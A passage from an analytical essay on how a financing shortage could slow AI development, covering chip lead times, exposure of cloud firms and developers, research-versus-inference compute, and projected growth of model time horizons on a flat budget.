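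Monthly rental prices for chips since the sell-off would be the most useful data. If they fell while the interest rates paid by CoreWeave and similar companies rose, money would have become the tighter limit. Better chips also push down the price of old ones, so prices have to be compared for chips of the same age and type. It would also help to know how many orders developers had cancelled and how much finished capacity had no tenant.

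Developers can also limit their own spending. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by taekim, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei complained in December 2025 that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or betting recklessly. taekim argues that Anthropic ordered too little compute because it underestimated demand. A company that could borrow more but chooses not to is not, strictly speaking, constrained by financing. However, if it holds back because it fears being unable to pay later, uncertainty about money is still slowing its research.

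Physical projects take longer as they get larger. The table gives the lead times in Epoch AI's 2025 article.

| Investment by one developer | What the developer has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | a very large data centre and its power plant | 2–3 years |
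| $30 billion | a major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Money can shorten some of these delays. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas similar projects usually take one to two years. Money does much less to speed up a chip factory.

A physical delay can also cause a financial one. Suppose a data centre has all its servers but waits a year for electricity. The owner's debt grows while the servers earn nothing, and only four years of their useful life remain when the power arrives. To make up for this at a required return of 10%, the data centre has to earn about $11 billion per gigawatt each year instead of $8.9 billion. A few such cases could make lenders warier even of projects with no power supply problem.

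### Who would run short first

A financing shortage would affect small cloud companies first, because they have large debts and few other sources of income. On 5 November CoreWeave's shares fell 12%, and those of Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN each fell more than 14%. Frontier developers rely on some of these companies. Cipher, for example, sponsors a 207-megawatt site for Anthropic, although investors lent $1.7 billion for it before construction began.

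The direct effect on the world's supply of computing would be limited at first. xAI and four of the larger chip-rental companies together spent about $38 billion on capital projects in 2025, a tenth of what the five largest cloud companies spent, according to Wachter and Wachter. A larger cloud company could also buy a bankrupt company's unfinished sites if it still expected demand to grow.

Model developers with little revenue would be next. Z.ai and MiniMax relied on investors to fund most of their research in 2025 and would have to cut it quickly if that funding stopped. OpenAI is far larger but still needs about as much money from investors as from customers. Anthropic has more cash and smaller losses, so its main danger is a long fall in revenue before its largest payments come due in the late 2020s. Google and Meta could keep paying for research with advertising revenue, although their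 shareholders might press them to spend less on it.

A shortage of money would probably reduce research more than other work at each developer. Inference brings in money at once, while an experiment may not lead to a better product for a year or two. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a developer with the same split cut its total computing by 20% without reducing inference, research computing would fall by 40%. A developer that feared falling behind might restrict free users' access instead.

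### Progress on a flat budget

Models would keep improving even if developers stopped increasing their budgets, because new chips would continue to get better and older ones would still work.

The relationships that Whitfill and colleagues estimated give a rough idea of how fast time horizons would grow. If better methods depend on growing research computing, horizons would grow about as fast as computing, by a factor of 1.5 a year. If methods kept improving at their old rate regardless of research computing, horizons would grow by a factor of about 2.1 a year. The table starts from the 27-hour horizon of November 2026.

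| Assumption | Growth per year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace continues | 10 times | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Flat budget, methods improve as before | 2.1 times | 57 hours | 121 hours |
| Flat budget, methods depend on computing | 1.5 times | 40 hours | 60 hours |

The flat-budget figures may be too low, because time horizons have recently grown faster than these relationships would imply and AI systems now do some of the research. Even so, a flat budget would reduce yearly improvement from tenfold to something closer to twofold, a far larger change than most stock market swings would cause.

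The effect of the slowdown would depend on the task. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compared a developer whose training budget grows every year with one whose budget stays the same. Both benefit from better chips and methods. The gap eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed test, because both developers approach the maximum. But the better-funded developer can stay ahead indefinitely on a measure without one, such as the length of task a model can complete.

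One of their examples involves two programmers. The first checks an AI system's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch. An AI developer on a flat budget would eventually satisfy her almost as well as a richer one. The second wants to hand over the longest project the system can manage, so he would notice the difference between the two developers' systems every year. A funding shortage would therefore delay systems that can work alone for weeks much more than it would delay reliable help with ordinary programming.

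A cut in funding would be worse than a flat budget, but its effects would not be permanent. If a developer permanently halved its spending on new computing, better chips would let it buy as much computing per year as before after about 21 months. By then, its best researchers might have left, and competitors with more money would be well ahead. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress would slow or level off before 2030, but they gave shortages of data and energy, not money, as examples of causes.
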